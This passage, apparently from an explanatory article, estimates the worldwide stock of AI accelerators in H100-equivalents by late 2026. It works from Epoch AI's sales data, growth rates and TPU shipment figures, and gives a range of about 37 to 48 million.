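Epoch AI also reports doubling times of seven months for the largest single AI data centre and nine months for the performance of leading AI supercomputers. Neither is an estimate of how fast the world total grows.

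### The total in late 2026

Epoch AI updated its sales data on 24 November 2026, but its overview of the release doesn't include a new world total. The published growth rates allow a rough estimate. If quarterly sales grew from 4.5 million H100e by a factor of 2.5 a year, designers sold about 22 million in the first three quarters of 2026. That would bring the total to about 42 million by the end of September.

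Google's chips fit that pace of 2.5-fold growth a year, which implies a doubling over three quarters. Broadcom's TPU shipments reached 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026, about twice the figure for the last quarter of 2025. Epoch AI separately estimates that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold over a year. If that figure covers the whole stock, the stock grew from 16 million in September 2025 to about 41.5 million a year later, which is a similar total. Both calculations use Epoch AI's sales data, so their agreement shows only that its figures are consistent with each other.

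The assumed growth rate affects the total less than the errors already in the data do. The total would be about 41 million with 2.2-fold annual growth and about 44 million with threefold growth. Applying the percentage range from the 2025 estimate gives a wider range of 37 to 48 million.
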